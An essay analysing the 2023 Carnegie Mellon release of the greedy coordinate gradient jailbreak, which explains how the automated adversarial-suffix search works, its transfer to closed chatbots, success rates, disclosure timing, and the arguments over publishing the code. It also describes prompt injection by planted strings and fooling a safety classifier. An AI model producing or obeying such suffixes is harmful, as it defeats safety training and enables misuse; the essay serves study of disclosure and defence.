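# The public release of the 2023 jailbreak suffix code and the arguments for and against it

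## What the Carnegie Mellon team published in July 2023

In July 2023 four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published an automatic way to make chatbots answer requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. The technique produces a string of mostly gibberish text, which a user adds to the end of a request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the technique in full, links to the code and shows some of the strings it produced. The researchers warned the chatbot companies beforehand and defended publishing the work in a short ethics statement.

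In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and an exploit is code or input that makes use of the flaw. Security researchers have argued for decades over how much of an exploit to publish and how soon. The 2023 release raised the same question about language models. The answer depends on what the team released and whom they told first, and accounts of those facts differ slightly.

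### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text from the internet. A lot of that text is abusive, false or dangerous, and the raw model will reproduce similar material, so developers train it again. Usually, people rate the model's answers, the developer fits a separate reward model to their preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Zou and colleagues call this alignment, and explain in a footnote that they use the word narrowly to mean training a model not to generate harmful content.

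After alignment training, public chatbots refuse obviously bad requests, but the models still contain material from the first round of training. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* opens with a popular cartoon of a tentacled monster wearing a smiley-face mask, where the mask represents alignment training.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks were common by the summer of 2023. Metz (2023), who covered the Carnegie Mellon findings for the New York Times, noted that people had been getting past ChatGPT's guardrails for months with clever prompts. People had to invent the scenarios in these prompts by hand, and providers could often patch them easily. Attempts to automate the work had mostly failed. Nicholas Carlini and co-workers had reported, also in 2023,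 that automatic search did not give them reliable attacks.

Researchers still had good reason to suspect that it could be done. For about ten years they had known that tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, and Matt Fredrikson, one of the four authors, had worked on such attacks in 2020. Language models use the same types of architecture. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later summary from Gray Swan, a company that members of the team founded, gives this as the reason for asking whether chatbots had the same weakness.

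### How the search for a suffix works

A chatbot user controls only part of the text that the model receives. The operator's instructions come before the user's message, and some text after it marks where the answer should begin. Zou and colleagues left the user's request unchanged and added an adversarial suffix after it, an often unreadable string of tokens that makes the model comply.

To find a good suffix by machine, one needs a number that measures how good a given suffix is. The obvious candidate is the probability that the model will write out some particular harmful text. The team rejected this for two reasons. There are many ways to answer a harmful question, so fixing one of them as the correct answer is arbitrary. It would also tie the suffix to a single question, and they wanted one that would work for many. They aimed at the first words of the answer instead. If $x$ is the whole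 input, suffix included, and $y$ is an opening that says yes and restates the request, the search tries to make the loss

$$L(x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

as small as possible, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model's answer begins with $y$. The harmful content itself appears nowhere in this formula. The bet is that a model which has already begun with a yes will carry on in the same vein, and in the experiments it usually did. Restating the request matters because a suffix can raise the chance of a plain "sure" in useless ways, for instance by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

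The search was the difficult part. An attacker can alter the pixels of an image by arbitrarily small amounts, but text comes in discrete tokens, and testing every replacement at every position in the suffix would take far too many runs of the model. The program therefore uses the gradient, which training algorithms also use to adjust a model. The gradient with respect to the input tokens gives a rough estimate of how much each swap would lower the loss. The program shortlists promising swaps by that estimate, runs the model on a random sample from the shortlist to get the true loss, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The team named the method greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

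Very little of this was new. An earlier method from 2020, AutoPrompt, also uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, but it picks one position in advance and considers replacements only there, whereas GCG considers all positions at each step. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change" and found that it had a surprisingly large effect for the same amount of computing. They say the attack's elements had already existed in very similar forms, and that combining them carefully made it reliable. They were puzzled that nobody had done this earlier. They guess that researchers on text attacks had been trying to fool classifiers, where adding a string of junk proves nothing, and that models worth jailbreaking had only recently appeared.

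Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, so the search runs on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download (the press of 2023 often called these models open source). To find a suffix that would work on more than one request and model, the team added up the losses over a set of harmful requests and several chatbots from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, then searched for a single suffix that lowered the total.

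Nobody outside OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could run such a search on ChatGPT, Bard or Claude. When an attack built on one model also works on another, this is called transfer, and it came as a surprise. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team first attacked Meta's freely downloadable chatbot. While they were discussing the result, Zifan Wang decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and it worked there too. Fredrikson said afterwards that the team had never planned to break the companies' closed models.

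### How well it worked

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark, AdvBench, to measure the attack. It contains 500 harmful strings, which are short texts such as threats or false claims, and 500 harmful behaviours, which are instructions to do something harmful. An attack on a string succeeds only if the model outputs it word for word, while an attack on a behaviour succeeds if the model makes any reasonable attempt to comply. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the attacked model complies.

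In the first experiments, the team attacked the same model it had used in the search, so it had full access to the model. The table below gives the results as percentages. "Own suffix" means the program built a separate suffix for each request. "Shared suffix" means it built one suffix for all requests, which the team tested first on the requests used in the search and then on 100 new ones.

| Model | Method | Exact string | Own suffix | Shared suffix, search requests | Shared suffix, new requests |
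|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

Two other search methods did far worse, never producing an exact string and never passing 11% on behaviours. AutoPrompt's showing on Vicuna is more interesting. Once Zou and colleagues had put it inside their own set-up, with the same objective and the same pooling of requests, the 2020 method matched GCG on new requests. GCG pulled ahead on Meta's Llama 2, the model that proved harder to attack, where it more than doubled the older method's rate. On Llama 2 the shared suffix also beat the suffixes built for single requests, 88% against 56%, which is not what one would expect, and the authors do not explain it. (They describe the 56% as success on "a vast majority of instances",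 which is generous.)

In the second set of experiments, the team tested suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco, unchanged, on chatbots whose parameters it did not have. The results are percentages of 388 harmful behaviours.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request plus an instruction to open with a yes | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
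| Suffix built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Several suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any one of several suffixes succeeds | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The headline numbers come from the bottom row, which uses the most favourable way to count: a request is a success if any of the suffixes works. A single short suffix succeeded on at most 47.4% of requests for GPT-3.5 and 34.5% for GPT-4. For PaLM 2, Google's model, the team checked eight answers per request and counted a success if one of them complied. However, when one author spent 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, nearly all of them succeeded.

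Claude 2 complied with about eight of 388 requests. To get the Claude 2 example they show, the researchers had to add a manual step before the request. They suspect that the chat version of Claude ran a content filter on the user's text before passing it to the model. They also caution that the table doesn't prove newer models are safer. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it is in some sense a small copy of GPT-3.5, and in image recognition, attacks are known to transfer easily between a model and its copies. The researchers say a fair test would involve building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and attacking those.

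The figures in the paper's text do not always match its tables. For GPT-3.5, the introduction gives a success rate of up to 84%, a later overview gives 87.9%, and the table gives 86.6%. For GPT-4, the overview gives 53.6% and the table 46.9%, so the paper's claim of "over 50%" elsewhere is supported by the overview but not by the table. The rate for exact strings on Llama 2 is 57% in one place and 55% in another. These differences do not change the overall picture much.

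The team counted an attack as a success if the chatbot tried to comply. They chose this standard because models differ in how well they can give, for example, correct instructions for an explosive, and because a person sometimes had to judge whether an answer amounted to a refusal. The success rates therefore measure how often the attack got past a chatbot's refusal, but not whether the answer would have helped a criminal.

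### What went public and what stayed private

The paper gives the loss function, pseudocode for both algorithms and comparisons with earlier methods. A competent machine-learning engineer could rebuild the attack from the paper alone.

The team also released the complete code and the benchmark. They had written 100 harmful strings and 50 harmful behaviours by hand, then used an uncensored chatbot to expand them to the full 1,000 entries. The behaviours are requests, with no harmful answers attached. The code carries the permissive MIT licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The code's list of updates shows that the team added a demonstration notebook on 16 August 2023 and announced a separate package, which they describe as fast and easy to use, on 1 August 2024. These additions reduced the skill needed to run the attack over the following year.

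The team was more careful with the suffixes, though it is hard to say how careful. Zou and colleagues write in the paper that "to mitigate harm we avoid directly quoting the full prompts", and the discussion that follows prints only two fragments of a few words. But the appendix, which documents complete answers from the chatbots, includes conversations that show a whole suffix next to the request. Those requests ask for a plan to destroy humanity, and the answers are no more detailed than a film synopsis.

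The project website, which has the same title as the paper, follows a similar policy more openly. It shows a few fixed before-and-after examples from GPT-3.5, including the strings, and visitors cannot enter their own requests. Zou and colleagues say they chose examples that demonstrate the problem but were "vague or indirect enough" to do relatively little harm, and they expected some of the exact strings to stop working eventually. Metz printed one suffix in the Times and reported that the researchers had revealed some of the suffixes they used but withheld others to prevent widespread misuse.

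So a handful of suffixes were public and a larger stock was not, which fits Metz's account and the website but is hard to reconcile with the paper's sentence about not quoting full prompts. Fast Company Middle East, relaying an interview in Wired, reported that Zico Kolter, another of the authors, had shown Wired new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and had said "We have thousands of these." He told Metz that one could make as many as one wanted in a short time. Withholding the strings therefore had a limited effect, since it left fewer ready-made ones to paste into a chatbot but did not stop anyone able to run the code on GitHub from making more.

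### Notice to the companies and their first replies

The release came on Thursday 27 July 2023, though the paper's title page is dated the following day. Metz reported that the researchers had disclosed their methods to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "earlier in the week". If the companies had no earlier warning, they got three or four days' notice at most, far less than is customary for software flaws.

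In the introduction to their paper, Zou and colleagues write that they shared "preliminary results" with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, but they give no date. Their ethics statement instead lists the organisations hosting the large closed models, which would exclude Meta. Both statements could be true if the team sent early findings to all four companies at some point and the finished method to three of them in the week before publication. The paper doesn't include enough detail to confirm this. The question mattered less for Meta, since a company cannot recall or patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

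Google had another way to learn of the attack. In the paper's acknowledgements, the four authors thank Carlini and Milad Nasr for many discussions during the project and for comments on several drafts, and the website lists both as co-authors affiliated with Google DeepMind. So two employees of an affected company probably knew about the attack before that week. Commenting on drafts is not the same as notifying their employer, though, and whether they told anyone else at Google is not on record.

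According to Fast Company Middle East, Kolter thought the companies had enough notice to block the precise attacks in the paper but not "to block adversarial attacks more generally". But on the day the paper appeared, Willison (2023) tried a published suffix on ChatGPT and reported in *27th July 2023*, a post on his link blog, that it "worked exactly as described".

The companies' first statements were polite and general. Hannah Wong of OpenAI told Metz that the company appreciated the disclosure and was "consistently working on making our models more robust against adversarial attacks". Elijah Lawal of Google said that Bard already had important guardrails "like the ones posited by this research", although the paper was about getting past guardrails, and that Google would keep improving them. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks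 and that "there is more work to be done". He also told Wired, as TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares* reported, that Anthropic was experimenting with ways to strengthen the base model's guardrails. Metz quotes nobody from Meta on the findings.

Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, reacted more strongly than the companies' spokespeople. He called the paper "a game changer" that could force the industry to rethink how it builds guardrails, and thought that a series of such discoveries might lead to legislation. In the remarks that Metz printed, none of the three spokespeople complained that the code was public or promised a general fix.

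## The authors' case for publishing in full

The ethics statement takes up three short paragraphs near the end of the paper, and the project website carries a slightly longer version. Zou and colleagues begin by admitting that their work could help people get harmful content out of public chatbots, then argue that they should publish it "in full" anyway. They wrote the statement as ordinary prose, but the reasoning breaks down into six premises:

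1. The technique is straightforward to implement.
2. Similar techniques had already appeared in the research literature.
3. Any dedicated team that wanted harmful content from language models would have found the technique in the end.
4. Manual jailbreaks already circulate widely, so the release adds little direct harm "for the time being".
5. The risk will grow as more people adopt language models and as models begin to act on their own, so people need to understand the danger.
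6. The team told the organisations hosting the closed models before publishing, so the printed examples will probably stop working.

If the technique is simple, already partly published and bound to be discovered by any dedicated team, then withholding it would only have delayed the people who meant to misuse it. Release adds little harm because manual jailbreaks already circulate, and it has the benefit of exposing the weakness before autonomous systems arrive.

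But a growing risk could equally be a reason to withhold the code, because code stays available once it is released. The argument for publishing works only if a warning is more useful before people build autonomous systems than afterwards, which Zou and colleagues seem to assume.

### The paper and the website compared

On the website, Zou and colleagues name the method described in the paper, the code, and the web page as the risky material. In the paper they write only "this research". A reader of the paper alone could take the statement as a defence of an academic article, but the website version explicitly covers the software.

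The paper calls it "important" to disclose the research in full, and the website calls it "proper". "Important" implies that publication does some good, while "proper" implies only that the team did nothing wrong by publishing. The paper describes the added harm as "small" and the website as "relatively small", presumably compared with the harm from manual jailbreaks, which the same sentence discusses.

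The website also describes the future danger more precisely than the paper does. It discusses systems that act on a model's interpretation of public material, such as web search results. An attacker could plant a string on a web page and wait for somebody else's model to read it, without typing anything into the chatbot himself. The paper mentions autonomous actions but omits this example, which is a pity, because the example explains why a method of getting rude answers from a chatbot could become a security problem for other people.

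The paper predicts that the strings it prints "will likely cease to function". The website says this only of "some of the exact strings", and only "after some time". That caution was justified, since a published suffix still worked on ChatGPT on the day of the release. Both acknowledge that nobody knows how to fix the underlying weakness, or whether it can be fixed.

### What the authors said elsewhere

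In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, Fredrikson said that the direct harms of making a chatbot produce toxic content "may not be especially severe" at the moment. He was concerned about systems that run without human supervision, which would need a reliable defence against hijacking. He also gave a reason for publishing that is not in the ethics statement. Working out how to mount an attack is often the first step towards a strong defence, he said, and many proposed defences for image classifiers build directly on the attacks.

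In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, a set of slides on Stanford University's website, Wang calls publishing the paper, the code and some example prompts "the right strategy". Wang argues that a chatbot saying mean things to its user does little harm for now, but agents that can read the web and take actions automatically would be "pretty scary". The team wanted to raise awareness before everyone rushed into building such agents.

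"Mean things" understates what the attack was for. Eight slides earlier, Wang shows sample requests from the team's benchmark, such as developing a virus to destroy a city's power grid and writing a tutorial on making a pipe bomb at home. The chatbots' answers to such requests may well have been useless, but the team measured only whether the chatbots tried to comply, not how good the answers were.

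Kolter gave the fullest defence. In a December 2023 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he jailbroke ChatGPT on stage to get a tutorial on hotwiring a car, and said he had no idea whether the instructions were right. He said some people would care about this because models will soon be far more capable and their training is this brittle, while others would answer that the same material, and much worse, is already on the internet. Kolter found both views reasonable and granted that a probably useless car-theft tutorial is "just not that big a deal".

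Kolter also argued that the attack was already a problem wherever a model handles text from strangers. He said that letting a language model read untrusted text amounts to running untrusted code. One example was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else. People can do this by hand, but an automatic search can also find a string that makes the model treat the hostile text as a legitimate instruction. Another example was Meta's Llama Guard, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe. On the day Meta announced it, Kolter's team ran its search and found a string that made Llama Guard label a bomb-making request as safe. Kolter acknowledged that Meta had not set out to resist such attacks.

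In July the paper used the phrase "for the time being" and treated the serious danger as mostly in the future. Less than five months later, one of the authors told an audience that the danger had arrived, at least for models built into larger systems. The revision of the paper from that same month still has the original wording.

Kolter repeated that releasing code, data and some attacks was the right strategy. The team had told the companies "a little bit beforehand", and he did not think the companies had done anything except filter out the exact string that appeared in the press. He wanted people who build things with language models to learn about the weakness through the publicity, and to use the models only with proper protections or where failure would do little harm.

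The possibility that nobody can repair the flaw is a better argument for going public than any in the ethics statement. Telling a vendor privately may be enough when the vendor can fix the problem. If nobody can, the people who most need to know are those deciding whether to let a model read their email or browse the web for them, and there is no way to tell them all privately.

The Center for AI Safety gave the same purpose in its *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, which says the paper came out "to prompt technical and social responses" and advises against using AI in some critical areas until defences improve. However, the newsletter opens by stating that language models can generate step-by-step instructions for creating a pandemic pathogen, and it calls the companies' safety controls "almost useless" against the new attack. If both statements were true, the claim that the release added little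 harm would be hard to believe. The same issue reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate that AI might be able to supply all the missing steps for a biological weapon in two to three years. The authors' calmer view fits his testimony better than the newsletter's opening does.

### The argument over open models

The newsletter also blames Meta, calling the attack "another risk enabled by Meta's open source model" and warning that one open model can endanger many other systems. But two of the paper's authors, Kolter and Fredrikson, told Fortune that it is better for researchers to study such attacks openly than for people to keep unpublished exploits to themselves, and that closing the models would leave attacks to those with plenty of money.

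In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, a blog post of 31 July 2023, the security writer Bruce Schneier worried that people would use the finding to argue against open source, because open models expose weaknesses that attackers can exploit in closed ones. He called this "a terrible argument" and compared it to old complaints about open-source software. He wrote that, at this stage, the knowledge gained from inspecting open systems is essential for learning how to harden closed ones.

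Both sides accept that the Carnegie Mellon team needed open-weight models to find its suffixes, but they disagree about whether anyone would have been safer if outsiders had not known about the weakness. ChatGPT had the weakness whether or not Vicuna was available to download, and anyone able to train their own model could have looked for it.

One weakness in the comparison with software is that bugs outsiders find in open programs can usually be fixed, whereas Schneier doubted that language models could ever be fully secured against this kind of attack. What defenders learn from open models may therefore make attacks harder without ending them. Schneier also argues only for keeping models open to inspection, so a person could agree with him and still think the team should have kept its attack code private.

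### What each premise supports

The team released a finding (that a program can build suffixes that also work on closed chatbots), the code that builds the suffixes, and some finished examples. The ethics statement treats these three releases as one decision, but its premises apply more strongly to some than to others.

| Premise | The finding | The code | Printed suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to implement | Supports it | Weak support: skilled readers could rebuild it | No bearing |
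| Similar forms in the literature | Supports it | Weak support: earlier code did not do this job reliably | No bearing |
| Any dedicated team would find it | Supports it | Covers dedicated teams only | Covers dedicated teams only |
| Manual jailbreaks already circulate | Supports it | Supports it if automation adds little | Supports it |
| Risk will grow, so warn people now | Strong support | Little bearing | Supports a few, as proof |
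| The team told the companies first | Little bearing | Little bearing | Supports it |

The case for publishing the finding is strong, although even that had a drawback. Anyone who learns that suffixes built on a small downloadable model can break ChatGPT also learns where to look for an attack. The announcement alone reveals more when the technique is simple.

The attack's simplicity is a weaker reason to release the code than it seems. If a skilled engineer can rebuild the attack from the paper, the code only saves that engineer some time, whether in defending chatbots or abusing them. The code matters most to people who could not or would not have rebuilt the attack. The premise about dedicated teams doesn't cover these people, so the case for releasing the code depends mainly on the claim that manual jailbreaks already gave them what they wanted.

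The authors make a good positive argument for releasing code, but outside the ethics statement. Part of it is Fredrikson's remark about defences, and the rest is in the paper's conclusion, where Zou and colleagues ask whether developers could train models to resist the attack. They have in mind adversarial training, in which a developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and trains it to give the right answer to the attacked request. A developer needs a working program for this, not just a description of the attack, and without released code every research group that wanted to try it would have to write its own.

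The printed suffixes need a separate defence. Pasting a string into a chatbot takes no skill, so it makes no difference whether the search that produced it was simple or already known. The remaining arguments are that manual jailbreaks did the same job, that the companies had been notified, and that the team picked examples it judged fairly harmless. The strings also served as proof, since it is hard to believe that a line of gibberish defeats ChatGPT until one has seen it happen. But printing the strings also helped them spread. The Times printed one, and within four days Schneier had reproduced it on his blog.

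Zou and colleagues say they left out full prompts to reduce harm, and Metz reported the same motive. But if the release as a whole added little harm, there was little to reduce. They probably thought ready-made strings would help people with no technical ability, which is a sensible concern. It also applies to the code, though to a lesser degree, because code lowers the skill an attack requires. In the ethics statement, the team gives no reason for withholding finished strings while releasing the program that makes them.

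### Was the attack really so easy to find?

The claim about earlier literature holds up well. In 2017, HotFlip used gradients to choose which token to replace, and in 2020 AutoPrompt improved on it by running the model on several candidates before choosing. Handwritten jailbreaks already told chatbots to begin their answers with "sure", and Carlini and co-workers had targeted the first word of the reply when attacking models that take images as well as text. In 2019 Eric Wallace and co-workers built single strings that worked on many inputs, and strings built on a small version of the language model GPT-2 also worked on a larger one. In 2023 Erik Jones and co-workers found that about half of a set of very short prompts, built on the open GPT-2 to produce toxic text, also worked on OpenAI's closed model davinci-002.

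Yet the same paper presents the attack as a breakthrough. Zou and colleagues call it "a new class of adversarial attacks" and write that most existing attacks had failed on this problem. Gray Swan later advertised the work as the "first-ever automated jailbreaking method" and said it had set off a "gold rush" of research. Fredrikson is now Gray Swan's chief executive, according to Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*. Researchers writing an ethics statement naturally stress how little they gave away, while a security company has an interest in stressing how new its founders' discovery was.

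Part of the disagreement is only about what counts as new. The ideas were old, but the ability to jailbreak a chatbot reliably and automatically was new. HotFlip, for example, dates from 2017 but could not have been used then to break ChatGPT. Because harm depends on what people can do, the age of the ideas does not settle whether releasing the code was harmful.

The comparison with manual jailbreaks has a similar problem. In the abstract, Zou and colleagues recommend their method because manual attacks need much ingenuity and are "brittle in practice". Later they suspect that automated attacks are so much faster and more effective that existing safety training may not be enough. But in the ethics statement they argue that automation adds little harm because manual attacks already work well enough. Both can be true only if misusers already had enough jailbreaks, since someone with one that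 works gains little from having many more.

The best reply on the authors' behalf is that a dedicated team would try a small recombination of known parts. In the authors' own tests, AutoPrompt matched GCG on new requests to Vicuna. So an attacker in early 2023 could have taken a published method, used it to make a model begin its answer by agreeing, and broken at least one open chatbot almost every time. The attacker could then have tried the result on ChatGPT for free. Wang jokes in his slides that "there is no Step 3" after attacking an open model and copying the string into a public chatbot.

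The timing also supports the reply. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so people had had only eight months to try to break a famous chatbot. The lack of an automated attack in that time is weak evidence that one was hard to build. Other researchers were also working on the problem. United Nations University's *New Research Demonstrates Automated Jailbreaking of Large Language Model Chatbots* describes Masterkey, a project that went online earlier the same month and borrowed from a known technique for attacking databases. Masterkey casts some doubt on the "first-ever" claim and suggests that automated jailbreaking would have arrived that summer anyway.

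Some facts weigh against the reply. AutoPrompt did much worse on Llama 2, and the team tested closed chatbots only with suffixes built with GCG, so the paper doesn't show whether the older method would have broken ChatGPT. In his talk, Kolter explained that many people had tried to optimise the model's internal numerical representations of words, where the mathematics is easier. The solutions they found usually matched no actual text, so nobody could type them into a chatbot. His team got results partly because it avoided that approach. He also called GCG about the simplest thing one could do with gradients, and said that the team's attempts to improve on it had not worked so far. But even a very simple method can take others a while to find, and readers of the paper learn which approaches to skip.

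Carlini's work is evidence both for and against the premise that "any dedicated team" would have found the technique. He had been publishing attacks on machine learning systems since at least 2017, but his group's automatic searches, reported in June 2023, fell short. If such experts could fail, "any dedicated team" is too broad. However, the working attack appeared only about a month later, and the December 2023 revision of the paper lists Carlini among its authors. Another capable group would probably have needed months rather than years, though this is a guess from a single case. That is enough to support the premise, because Zou and colleagues claim only that such a team would "ultimately" have found the technique.

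## The case against releasing the code

The first reactions to the release expressed alarm about the chatbots rather than the release itself. Metz quoted Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had helped test the technology behind ChatGPT before its launch, on "the brittleness of the defenses we are building". Willison called the paper fascinating. In *AI #23*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz chose the attack as one of the week's two main items because it seemed to reliably defeat the usual training on human ratings.

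Schneier's post drew 33 comments, and none of the commenters complained that the program was on GitHub. They argued about filters, library books and whether anybody would trust a chatbot's bomb recipe. One thought that a user who tried it would probably build a dud or blow himself up.

The complaints that did appear were about open-weight models. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter blamed Meta, and Jeremy Kahn argued in Fortune that the findings were bad news for open-source AI. Neither complaint was an argument against releasing the code, since the attack would have embarrassed Meta just as much without the release. Nobody in this coverage said that the team should have kept the code private.

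The strongest arguments against the release come from work on risky publication in general, written years before the attack existed. The most useful is *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which examines whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people trying to stop them.

### Dedicated teams and everyone else

Zou and colleagues wrote that "any dedicated team" would eventually find the technique. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against this kind of reasoning because the most capable wrongdoers are only some of all wrongdoers. They had in mind state disinformation campaigns, whose engineers might well build a text generator without help.

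Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can use the knowledge but would not have discovered it themselves. The zone shifts with what researchers publish. A new insight helps strong researchers who had just missed it, while code helps weaker ones, because strong researchers can rebuild the program from the paper. Good exploit code extends the zone to people with very little skill. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the security slang for someone who runs other people's attacks without understanding them.

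In 2023, the suffix program helped people such as students and hobbyists, who could install software and get hold of a suitable computer but could not write the search themselves. A machine-learning engineer could have managed without the program, and someone who could only copy and paste had no use for it. The code let students and hobbyists generate new suffixes whenever they wanted. Shevlane and Dafoe list sharing among attackers as a separate factor, and it matters a good deal here because one hobbyist with the program can supply suffixes to any number of people who only know how to paste.

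Clive Robinson, one of Schneier's commenters, wrote that anyone who asks a chatbot how to build a bomb wants "a recipe to follow not knowledge to guide them". That supports the case against release, since people who want recipes are the ones a ready-made attack helps. Robinson drew a more reassuring conclusion, that such people are careless and tend to get noticed early.

A defender of the release would say that casual misusers already had handwritten jailbreaks, which also only need to be pasted in. A hobbyist whose machine can run the search on Vicuna can probably also run an uncensored chatbot and ask it directly. The code is worth the trouble only to someone who wants an answer from a stronger closed model such as GPT-4 and cannot get it with a handwritten prompt. The ethics statement contains no estimate of how many such people there were.

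### What Shevlane and Dafoe weigh

They ask the same questions about attackers and defenders and compare the answers. The last column below applies the questions to the suffix code, which they did not do.

| Whose position | Question | The suffix code in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Would they get the knowledge anyway? | Skilled teams probably; hobbyists not by themselves |
| Attackers | Can they use what is published? | Yes, with some technical skill, a suitable computer and a downloadable model |
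| Defenders | Would they get it anyway? | Not soon: Carlini's group had tried and fallen short |
| Defenders | How many more people will look for a solution? | Potentially many, since any laboratory could run the attack |
| Defenders | Does an effective solution exist? | Nobody knew of a general one |
| Defenders | Can the solution reach everyone? | Quickly for hosted chatbots; not for copies people had downloaded |

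Shevlane and Dafoe do not accept the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that a paper adds little to what is already in print. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every group reasons that the next one will publish anyway, everything gets published, and each group can truthfully say that it made little difference.

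This rule would exclude the premise that similar techniques had already appeared in the literature, which seems too strict. AutoPrompt had been public since 2020, and no norm could change that. The rule works better against the argument that someone else was about to release a suffix program. Such a release was likely but had not happened, and whether another group publishes depends partly on the norms that researchers adopt.

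Their paper grew out of a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions for fear that they would be used to produce fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase borrowed from computer security, and the replies drew on the same field. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, and published the code. The team argued that malicious actors could easily build their own, that defenders need to study the attack, and that secrecy makes poor security. Four years later Zou and colleagues gave much the same reasons for releasing their code.

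Shevlane and Dafoe think these reasons hold for software because of how software flaws are found and fixed. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may already know about the one being published. Publishing a flaw after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch therefore does little harm and prompts a real repair.

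They doubt that AI misuse is like this, because much of it exploits people's habits. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch will stop employees from trusting a voice they know. Detectors are of limited help because someone can train the generator to evade them. Screening telephone calls for fake voices would also require surveillance and heavy computing, and would raise false alarms about ordinary conversations. They tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

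This argument does not fit jailbreaks well. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it can change the system for every user at once, at least as easily as a software maker can send out an update. But OpenAI had no complete fix to deploy. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system", and Schneier's doubts about a full fix suggest that this one is.

The closest match among their examples is Matt Blaze's 2003 work on locks. Blaze, who came from computer security, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The Carnegie Mellon team had also found a flaw that nobody could easily repair, and came from a field that customarily publishes flaws.

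Blaze's case also supports the argument for release. A landlord who hears about the trick can stop using master keys on important doors, which is roughly the response Kolter wanted from companies building products on language models. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework considers only security. They say the general benefits of open science could outweigh a net loss in security, so a release can fail their test and still be justified.

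### A permanent release and a temporary estimate

Zou and colleagues judged the added harm small "for the time being", but nobody can recall code once people have copied it. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to look past the weaknesses of a single model or paper and consider the methods that will develop from it. In 2019 some people dismissed concerns about GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer towards a chosen subject. Later models, including Grover, accepted guidance such as an article's title, which began to remove that obstacle. A critic could make the same argument about the suffix code, which was slow and fiddly in July 2023 but which others could make faster and simpler.

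The description of the method is as permanent as the code, however. If the team had published only the paper, somebody would have written a program from the pseudocode and put it online. A search program also does not grow more dangerous by itself, because what it can extract depends on the models that companies offer later and how well they protect them.

The critic also argues that warning the companies in advance offered little protection. On the project website, Zou and colleagues distinguish their attack from handwritten jailbreaks by the "virtually unlimited number" of strings it can make. If that is its advantage, blocking the published strings does little to reduce the harm. A software vendor with a few weeks' warning can fix a flaw, but OpenAI, with any amount of warning, could block only a few strings while the program went on producing others.

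An anonymous reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that if a program can produce the strings automatically, a company can also produce them and feed them to a filter. Another reader suggested rejecting input that looks like garbage. Both ideas are reasonable, and the first requires the attack program. But the researchers could have sent the program privately to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the first idea supports sharing the code with them more than it supports publishing it.

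### A warning without the tool

Zou and colleagues said they hoped to make the dangers clear. One argument against releasing the code is that a paper with success rates and a few screenshots would have done that. Policymakers and product managers do not run gradient searches, so they had no use for the code, and newspapers would have covered the story in much the same way without it. On this view, the team could have published the finding without the code and lost very little of the benefit it claimed.

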